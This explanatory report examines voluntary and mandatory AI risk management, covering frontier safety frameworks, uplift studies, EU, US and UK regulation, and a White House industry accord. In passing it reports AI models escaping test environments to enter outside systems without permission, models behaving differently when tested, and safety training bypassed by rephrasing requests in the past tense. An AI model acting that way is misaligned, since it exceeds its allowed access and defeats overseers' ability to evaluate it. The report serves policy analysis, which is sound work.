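# Voluntary and Mandatory AI Risk Management: The Gap Between Deployment and Oversight

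## What AI risk management is, and what makes it voluntary or mandatory

AI risk management means identifying, assessing, reducing and overseeing the risks of an AI system, before and after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, found that most risk management initiatives are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements.

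This report covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. The company that trains such a model is its developer. A deployer puts the model to use, as a bank does when it builds a customer assistant on a model it rents from another company. One company can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains models and offers them to the public in ChatGPT. Companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers, though each law defines the group differently. The division between developers and deployers matters for risk because a developer can change what a model has learned, while a deployer is often closer to the people who use it.

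A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm from a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for misuse, and protect the trained model's files from theft. They usually report some of this in a system card (or model card), a document published with a new model that describes its tests, limits and safeguards.

### The four parts of risk management

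Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, so a remote chance of mass death can be a greater risk than a daily nuisance. Standards bodies describe risk management in different terms, but Bengio and colleagues find the same four components in most of these descriptions: identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance. All four can be illustrated by the danger that a model might help a novice without scientific training make a biological weapon.

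Identification means finding and describing the ways harm could occur. One common method is threat modelling, which Meta and Anthropic both use. Staff work out who might misuse the model, what that person would have to do, and where the model could help. For biological weapons, staff separate gaps in knowledge, which a chatbot might help fill, from practical obstacles such as obtaining equipment and regulated materials, where its help is less obvious. Some experts think these practical obstacles still stop most novices. The exercise produces a list of abilities worth testing for.

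Analysis and evaluation means estimating how large the risk is and comparing it with a standard of what is acceptable. The most direct method is the uplift study, in which two groups attempt the same task, one with the model and the other with only the internet. The difference between their results is the uplift. These studies cannot involve real weapons work, because it could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, and publishing the results could help an attacker. Researchers therefore often substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

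The findings have been mixed. Early uplift studies found little or no effect, but their participants were few and possibly unrepresentative, and newer models soon made the results outdated. A later study, which Anthropic reported in 2025, found that models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help on such substitute tasks. On a written test, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. It is uncertain how much any of this adds to the real danger, because building a working weapon takes more than a good answer about a protocol. A test that finds no problems is also weak evidence of safety, since testers with little time or access often miss them.

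Mitigation means choosing and using measures that reduce the risk. Many developers organise it around if-then commitments: if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices create and use such a weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict how it offers the model and monitor use in real time. In practice, it has been hard to establish whether a model meets that condition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each found that their tests could not rule out such help. All three applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Since users can sometimes get around a safeguard by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller ones, developers also practise defence-in-depth, placing several safeguards in sequence so that one may catch what another has missed.

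Governance determines who may approve a release, who is accountable for a mistake and who must be told about it. In incident reporting, for example, a company records what happened when its system caused or nearly caused serious harm, and notifies an authority. If a user got past a model's filters and obtained dangerous instructions about a pathogen, a report would let the authority warn other developers. It would also lead the company's staff to re-examine their threat model and ask why they had not foreseen the incident. This feedback makes the four parts of risk management a cycle, with governance at the centre.

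### The scale from voluntary to mandatory

Each of these practices can be voluntary, mandatory, or somewhere in between. A company may choose to run an uplift study, or it may be required to run one in order to sell the model. How voluntary or mandatory a rule is depends on who sets it, who checks whether companies follow it, and what happens to a company that does not.

A company's own policy is the most voluntary form of AI risk management. Frontier developers often publish theirs as a frontier safety framework, a plan that names the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The company writes the policy and decides, sometimes through an internal committee, whether it has complied. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. A breach may damage the company's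 reputation, and the company is free to rewrite the policy. Contract, tort and criminal law still apply if the model injures someone, even though the policy is voluntary.

A pledge brokered by government adds a second party. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control in it:

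- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities during training and use, including biosecurity risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as "morally binding". The signatories have since agreed to hire their own outside auditors by 31 December and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). A signatory that misses a deadline faces political pressure and bad publicity, but no penalty under the accord.

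Codes of practice are harder to classify because calling them voluntary can understate their legal weight. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. It gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which is mandatory. Independent experts drafted the code under the European Commission, which also supervises compliance with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. A company may legally decline to sign, but it must then show in some other way that it meets its legal duties, and it faces penalties under the Act if it fails to meet them.

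A disclosure law makes it mandatory for developers to publish or report certain information, but leaves the choice of safeguards to them. California's SB 53, for example, sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting. The authority that enforces such a law checks whether the required documents exist and are true, and it can penalise developers for failing to disclose or for making false statements. A developer with weak safeguards may therefore comply by describing them accurately. However, a disclosure law can also hold a company to the plan it has published, which gives the company's own commitments legal force.

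Legislators go further when they impose a duty to apply safeguards. The developer must then reduce the risk, and a regulator or court judges whether it has done enough. A developer that fails can be fined, ordered to change the product or, where the law allows victims to sue, made to pay damages. The EU AI Act contains such safety requirements as well as transparency rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that US Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft with a duty of care for AI companies. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It is hard to say which steps are reasonable because there is little evidence on how well particular safeguards work.

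Approval before release is the strictest form of mandatory risk management. A developer may offer a model only after an authority has examined and cleared it, much as medicines regulators do with a new drug. Releasing a model without clearance is an offence even if no one is harmed. The Senate draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models, which is close to approval but weaker, because a developer can release a model if the government does nothing.

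The table follows the biological weapons test through all six positions.

| Type of rule | Who decides that the developer must test | Who checks | What follows if the developer skips the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own policy | The developer | The developer's own staff | Criticism, if outsiders find out |
| Pledge brokered by government | The developer and the government, by agreement | An auditor that the developer hires | Political pressure and bad publicity |
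| Code that helps show compliance | The drafters of the code, once the developer signs | The authority that enforces the underlying law | The developer must show in another way that it obeys the law |
| Disclosure law | The developer, which must report what it does | An authority, which compares the report with the facts | Nothing, if the developer admits it; a penalty, if it conceals it |
| Duty to apply safeguards | The legislature, directly or through a regulator | A regulator or a court | A fine, an order or damages |
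| Approval before release | The approving authority | The same authority, before release | The model stays off the market |

Actual rules mix these types, and one model can fall under several at once. The types are ordered only by legal force, so a precise pledge checked by a competent auditor could reveal more than a vague, unenforced statute.

### The governance gap

Public institutions need certain abilities to make any type of rule work. The governance gap is the difference between what deployed AI systems can do and what those institutions can see, test and require.

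Institutions can *see* only the information that reaches them. In the biological weapons example, this would include whether the developer ran an uplift study, how many people took part and what they managed to do. Bengio and colleagues report that policymakers have limited access to information about how companies test and monitor for emerging risks, and about how well the countermeasures work. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Some institutions can see more than others. The US government has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to make the framework public. A confidential review may inform the officials who conduct it without informing legislators, researchers or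 other governments.

To *test* is to check a developer's claim independently. This requires access to the model, staff who know how to examine it, and a test that measures the right thing. In the United States, some of that access comes by agreement. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, leads the evaluations. Technical staff are scarcer, and some institutions struggle to build enough expertise to engage with AI research at all. In biology, a government may have an advantage over the companies because much of the relevant weapons data is classified. Even well-equipped testers face the problem that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use and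 may behave differently in each.

An institution's legal powers determine what it can *require*. An agency might establish that a model gives novices dangerous help but have no authority to delay its release or require a better filter. Rules can also fail to cover some risky models. Some apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold, on the assumption that more training makes a model more capable and therefore riskier. But developers can now also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

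An institution can have one of these abilities and lack the others. A testing agreement gives officials access to a model but not the power to stop its release. An agency with that power but no biologists on staff would have to rely on the developer's account of what the uplift study found.

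## Why most AI risk management is still voluntary

To regulate AI risk by law, a government needs a standard that drafters can write down, facts to base it on, a majority willing to pass the law, and an authority with power over the companies concerned. A company can adopt its own policy without any of these. Bengio and colleagues sort the difficulties that policymakers face into four groups: gaps in scientific understanding, information that only developers hold, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. Any one of these difficulties can stop a rule before a legislature votes on it.

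### What keeps rules from being written

In mature industries where failures kill people, regulators can often set a maximum failure rate for a system, and engineers can show that the system stays below it. Nobody can yet show this for a general-purpose AI model. Developers train a model on a mathematical objective, such as predicting the next word, that only partly matches what they want the model to do. Researchers often cannot trace why a given input led to a given output.

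Existing tests do not reliably show whether an AI model is safe. A model can use shortcuts to score well on a multiple-choice benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Other researchers bypassed safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Legislators who want to require safe models therefore have no good measurement to put in the statute. Their remaining choices are to prescribe a testing procedure, which may miss the danger, or to impose a general duty, which leaves companies unsure what they must do.

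Legislators also lack facts that developers have. A developer knows what data went into its model, which safety problems came up during training and how the model did in internal tests, but it discloses only some of this. Some of the secrecy legitimately protects intellectual property and the security of the model, but legislators need the missing details to draft rules. Researchers have shown, for example, that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Legislators who wanted to require filtering would have to know what developers already remove, what the filtering costs and how much useful knowledge of biology the model loses. Outsiders can rarely find out by building a comparable model, because a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most of the evidence for writing a rule comes from the companies it would bind.

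Market failures are usually a reason to regulate, but competition can make governments reluctant to regulate AI. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a woman without her consent, she bears the harm and the developer bears almost none of it, so the developer has too little reason to prevent it. She could sue, but it is hard to trace such a harm to a particular design choice, and the developer, the firm that built the application and the user can each blame the others. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful one. Governments that regard AI as a strategic industry have the same worry about rival countries, so they may hesitate to burden their own companies even if they accept that those companies do too little about risk.

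Major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI models improve from month to month. Governments can also delay a law after passing it, as the European Union did with its rules for high-risk AI systems. Another difficulty is jurisdiction. The same model may be used in products for hospitals, banks and schools, each with its own regulator, and those regulators may have no authority over the model itself. Of the notable AI models released in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, so most other countries would be writing rules mainly for foreign companies. An international agreement could help, but governments negotiate such agreements slowly and give up some freedom of action when they sign.

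### The evidence dilemma

Because of these gaps in science and information, policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma." Models change quickly, but evidence about their risks and how to reduce them emerges slowly. A government that acts early may entrench a useless or harmful rule, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

Biological weapons illustrate the dangers of both regulating too early and waiting for conclusive evidence. Suppose a legislature required every developer to give its models a fixed set of biology questions and to hold back any model that scored above a certain mark. Within a year, all new models might score above the mark, including those with good safeguards, or models might recognise the questions as a test and answer differently. Developers would still have to pay for a test that provided little information,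 and the public might be reassured by it. Waiting is also dangerous, because the most conclusive evidence that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon would be an attack.

A legislature can repeal a bad rule, although slowly once companies and officials have built their work around it, whereas nobody can reverse a mass poisoning. This favours acting early against harms that are severe and permanent, and waiting on those that are mild and easy to correct. People still disagree about when to act because they lack evidence on how likely the severe harms are. Several jurisdictions, including China, the European Union and the United States, have responded with measures that generate evidence, such as safety evaluations, disclosures and incident reporting. Most of these measures are too recent for anyone to know how useful they are.

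Developers decide how much testing is enough before a model is released, because they have the model, the staff and, in most places, the legal right to release it. They can adopt a policy within weeks and revise it after the next model. They also have reasons to do so, since a dangerous product can bring lawsuits and bad publicity, and a visible safety policy can weaken the case for a law. Voluntary practice, which requires no decision from legislators, is therefore usually what remains when they cannot agree on a rule.

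### Why companies that would rather test may still rush

How well companies keep to voluntary practices depends on what they gain by abandoning them. In a simple game that illustrates the problem, companies A and B are each about to release a model. Each must choose whether to test it fully or rush it out, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them, using numbers invented for illustration.

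| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B tests, company A gets 3 by testing and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by rushing. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by rushing. B's payoffs are the same, so both rush and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test does not change it, because a company that trusts its rival's promise still gains 1 by breaking its own.

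A law can change these payoffs. Let *p* be the expected penalty for rushing, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authority detects the breach. Rushing is now worth 4 − *p* against a rival that tests and 1 − *p* against one that rushes. Testing is still worth 3 and 0 respectively, so it is the better choice in both cases when *p* is greater than 1. If the authority detects only 10% of breaches, the fine must exceed 10 to deter rushing, which is more than twice the most a company can earn. If it detects half of them, a fine just above 2 is enough. An authority with poor access to models therefore has less information for writing rules and needs larger fines to enforce them.

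The result changes again if B is in another country and the law does not reach it. B faces no penalty, so it rushes. A faces a penalty above 1, so it tests, and gets 0 while B gets 4. An untested model still reaches the market, and A's country loses the business. Legislators who foresee this have a reason not to pass the law.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can gain speed by giving up safety, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. The danger can grow with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It can also grow as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting corners could put it ahead. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue in *The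 Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust each other to do the same and when a careful company loses little if its rival is not careful.

Some of what the two-company game leaves out makes the picture less bleak. Real companies release one model after another. Suppose each company tests as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other has rushed. A company that rushes then gets 4 now and 1 for every later release, instead of 3 each time. With these numbers, rushing is worthwhile only for a company that values each release at less than a third of the one before it. Long-term rivals could therefore keep testing without any law, provided each can see whether the other has tested, which is often difficult for outsiders. Also, if a scandal or the loss of cautious buyers reduced the reward for rushing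 from 4 to below 3, a company would prefer to test whenever it expected its rival to test. The precautions that leading developers have already taken with biology suggest that the real rewards favor rushing less strongly than those in the table.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. The table counts only the companies' gains and losses, so the outcome in which both rush may be much worse for the public than its score of 1 suggests. The game also treats testing as all or nothing, but a company under pressure can shorten its tests and still report that it ran them.

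### California's veto and the fight over preemption

California came close to imposing a binding safety duty on AI developers in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train and using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply.

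Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models outside its scope might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on more evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure.

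By then, opponents of state rules had turned to preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. By November, Republican lawmakers were looking for another way to preempt state laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but Congress did not pass that attempt either.

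President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Federal law displaces state law through the Constitution, a statute, or a regulation that a statute authorises. The privacy group EPIC has made a similar argument against every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Even so, states were increasingly regulating AI by June, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026), and Illinois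 lawmakers had just passed a safety bill for frontier models.

On 20 March 2026 the White House (2026) published a National Policy Framework, which recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and stop states from regulating AI development at all. States would also lose the power to penalise a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. They would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The administration wanted national security agencies to have the technical capacity to understand frontier models. It opposed creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI and proposed no federal safety duty for frontier developers to replace the state rules. Had Congress adopted the recommendations as written, protection against catastrophic risks would have depended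 largely on the companies' own policies.

The administration's attitude shifted the following month, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Officials who had dismissed such risks for months changed what they said and did, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, which combined duties on frontier developers with a three-year preemption clause. The duties covered transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

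Bullock judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought that its sweeping preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good as written. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A federal floor would let states add stricter rules, while a ceiling would prevent this even if the federal duties proved too weak. The sponsors argue that fifty sets of rules are costly to follow, especially for small companies. That cost is real, but it is a weaker argument for preemption when the federal standard is less demanding.

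Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with four co-sponsors, two from each party. Whether it covers a company depends on how much the company invests in AI research and development, a different test from the one Newsom rejected. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee in September. Stan reported that the Senate draft with a duty of care would also override state AI laws. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, disagreed over who should run the safety tests and had published no text. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

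Congress had still not passed a preemption law by early December 2026, and the federal government was relying on agreements such as the September accord. The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers starting in January. Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates for Democratic leader that the Senate "is acting too slowly" and proposed a select committee on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). One of them, Chris Van Hollen, responded with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026).

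These plans face an obstacle in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate and Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats. Trump can also veto what passes. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued in June that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan compromise, and the election has not changed that. A likely bargain would give Republicans preemption in return for federal duties that Democrats consider strong enough, but the 2026 drafts did not settle how strong those duties must be. Lisa Klaassen, Kate Klonick and Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, though they think a federal standard has become possible.

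### The United Kingdom's deferred bill

The British government has not passed an AI law, although it has had a parliamentary majority and a well-regarded testing body, the AI Security Institute. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, but no such bill has followed. Existing regulators still govern AI through general laws on subjects such as data protection and product safety. In September 2026 a government spokesperson conceded that this might not always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

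In October the British government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Elle Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). In November a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including no statutory power to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system. But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI and said that testing before release should not become a legal duty.

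Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that Reynolds feared a country that regulated alone could lose access to the most advanced models. In the race example, Britain has little power over either company, and both can withdraw their products from Britain. Officials also worry that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator, because that access depends on the companies' cooperation.

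It is uncertain whether companies would leave. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The European Union has set binding terms, and many companies have signed its code of practice. But the EU has more than six times Britain's population, so a company would lose far more customers by leaving the EU.

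## The case for keeping risk management voluntary

Britain's ministers defend the absence of an AI law mainly by arguing that one country cannot act alone. The Trump administration goes further and treats voluntary risk management as the better policy. On the day of the White House accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The administration had already written in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". That plan mostly sets tasks for government rather than companies (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

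The case for keeping risk management voluntary rests on claims about who understands the models, how fast the technology changes, what mandatory rules would cost, and what rival countries would do in the meantime.

### Who knows the models, and who can keep up

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. President Trump made this point in September 2026, telling reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A developer's staff have watched the model through training and can change it when they find a fault. An outside inspector would start without this knowledge and might demand a safeguard that does little and miss an important one.

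But a company that knows about a danger may still not act on it. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. OpenAI's staff had the relevant knowledge, and their managers were in a hurry. Developers' expertise is therefore a good reason to let them design their own controls, but a weaker reason to let them alone judge whether those controls are good enough.

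Defenders also argue that statutes become outdated too quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the proposals in a House task force's December 2024 report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology less than two years later. Similarly, the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators had to add such rules while they were negotiating the rest of the act.

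The European case also suggests an answer to the objection. The Act sets broad duties for general-purpose models and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which is easier to revise than a statute. Johnson's second reason for the lack of a law, that consensus had been "elusive", concerns Congress and would apply even if the technology were not changing.

A related worry is that a law would lock in immature methods and keep companies running outdated tests. Under a voluntary system, a company can replace a test as soon as its staff lose confidence in it. Anthropic, for example, published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023 and had substantially rewritten it twice by February 2026.

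### How a frontier safety framework works

Frontier safety frameworks are the main evidence that voluntary practice can be more than a statement of good intentions. They vary between companies, but most follow the same sequence:

1. The company sets a capability threshold, which describes something a model might be able to do that would make it much more dangerous. A threshold might be the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, or to carry out a major cyberattack with little human help.
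2. Staff test each new model to see whether it has reached the threshold or is getting close. They usually test a version without its refusal training, because a model that declines to answer reveals little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals.
3. The framework links each threshold to safeguards that the company must have in place before it releases a model that reaches it. Some safeguards limit what users can obtain from the model, and others protect its files from theft.
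4. Senior managers compare the test results with the safeguards and decide whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, or hold it back.

Anthropic went through these steps with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach the threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. The policy required safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for any model past that point. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under the less demanding ASL-2.

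In one of the tests, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. A good plan is still far from a weapon, and Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic had ruled this out for every previous model and could not do so for Opus 4, so its policy required it to treat Opus 4 as though it had crossed.

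The policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May with the ASL-3 safeguards in place. Separate AI models, called classifiers, checked conversations in real time and blocked content that could help with weapons. Outsiders could earn rewards for finding ways around the classifiers. To protect the model's files, Anthropic required two people to authorise access and limited how much data could leave the systems that held them, which makes large files harder to steal. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed under ASL-2 because the tests did rule out the danger in its case.

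Defenders of voluntary practice find this example encouraging. Anthropic acted on ambiguous evidence when no American law required it to test for biological risk. A regulator who had to prove that the model was dangerous before demanding stronger safeguards would probably have failed. Companies also sometimes hold models back. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that, the day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing the company's progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

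Still, the Opus 4 decision was fairly easy, because the safeguards were ready and Anthropic did not have to give up the release. A framework is harder to follow when a model has crossed a threshold, the safeguards are months away and a rival is about to launch. Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped the unconditional promise to hold back in such cases. The company reasoned that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. So a company that is free to improve a test quickly can also loosen a commitment quickly, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which it has done.

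### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is the most ambitious American attempt to turn such company policies into a common practice without passing a law. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea the week before, while talking with Speaker Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported the accord's origin. Zuckerberg sent round a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. Companies and officials agreed on the accord faster than any legislature could have produced a law on the subject, partly because the companies wrote their own obligations.

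Trump signed it alongside Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Reports from September list Musk's company as xAI, while the White House statement of December lists it as SpaceX. SpaceX is the better name, because xAI is now part of it. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch at which the others agreed to the text. All six companies that signed are American.

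The document, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", begins from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then sets out the four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. The internal controls must monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment, where alignment means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. These controls should cover, for example, cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

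That last clause responds to incidents that AI companies had disclosed. Mascellino describes four from Anthropic, in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and others from Meta and OpenAI. The accord thus addressed a newly visible danger within weeks, the kind of responsiveness its supporters claim for voluntary measures.

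The internal team, the external auditor and the board committee all check these internal controls. But the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. An auditor could truthfully report that weak biosecurity filters were operating as intended if they worked as designed. The accord sets no capability thresholds like those in the companies' own frameworks, and it does not say when a company must hold a model back.

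The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices as models improve. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but promised to take them whether or not the law requires it, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Zuckerberg and Amodei called it a start. Amodei added that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

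The accord carries no penalty for companies that break it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with people who misuse models, and Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can sue companies that deceive consumers about their products, so a signatory that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord might face a deception claim, although nothing in the accord provides for one.

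The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed on the first deadlines. Stan lists them, drawing on the White House statement.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do | What no date covers |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | When the auditor must finish its work |
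| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the full controls must be in operation |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | When the companies will define the "critical areas" that the controls cover |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | When the company must correct any failings the committee finds |

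The board meeting is the least firm of these commitments. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said that companies had committed to the minimum standards, but only that they "will aim" to hold the board meeting by the end of January. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that nobody has yet defined the "critical areas", though the examples in the September text give some idea of them. Faisal also reports that the roadmaps should cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

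The dates make the accord easier to check. In January anyone will be able to ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, and a refusal to answer would be telling. The dates are less useful for judging whether a company's models are safer, because it could meet every deadline in the table with an auditor who has not yet examined a model and standards that it wrote itself. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing", as Rugaber and colleagues report, but Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan thought that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety research.

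### What binding rules would cost

Defenders of voluntary measures often say that binding rules would cost too much, especially for small companies. The best-known figures come from the debate over the EU AI Act. In 2021, Andrea Renda and colleagues prepared the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* for the European Commission. The study lists the tasks the proposed rules would create for a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, and estimates the working time and other expenses for each.

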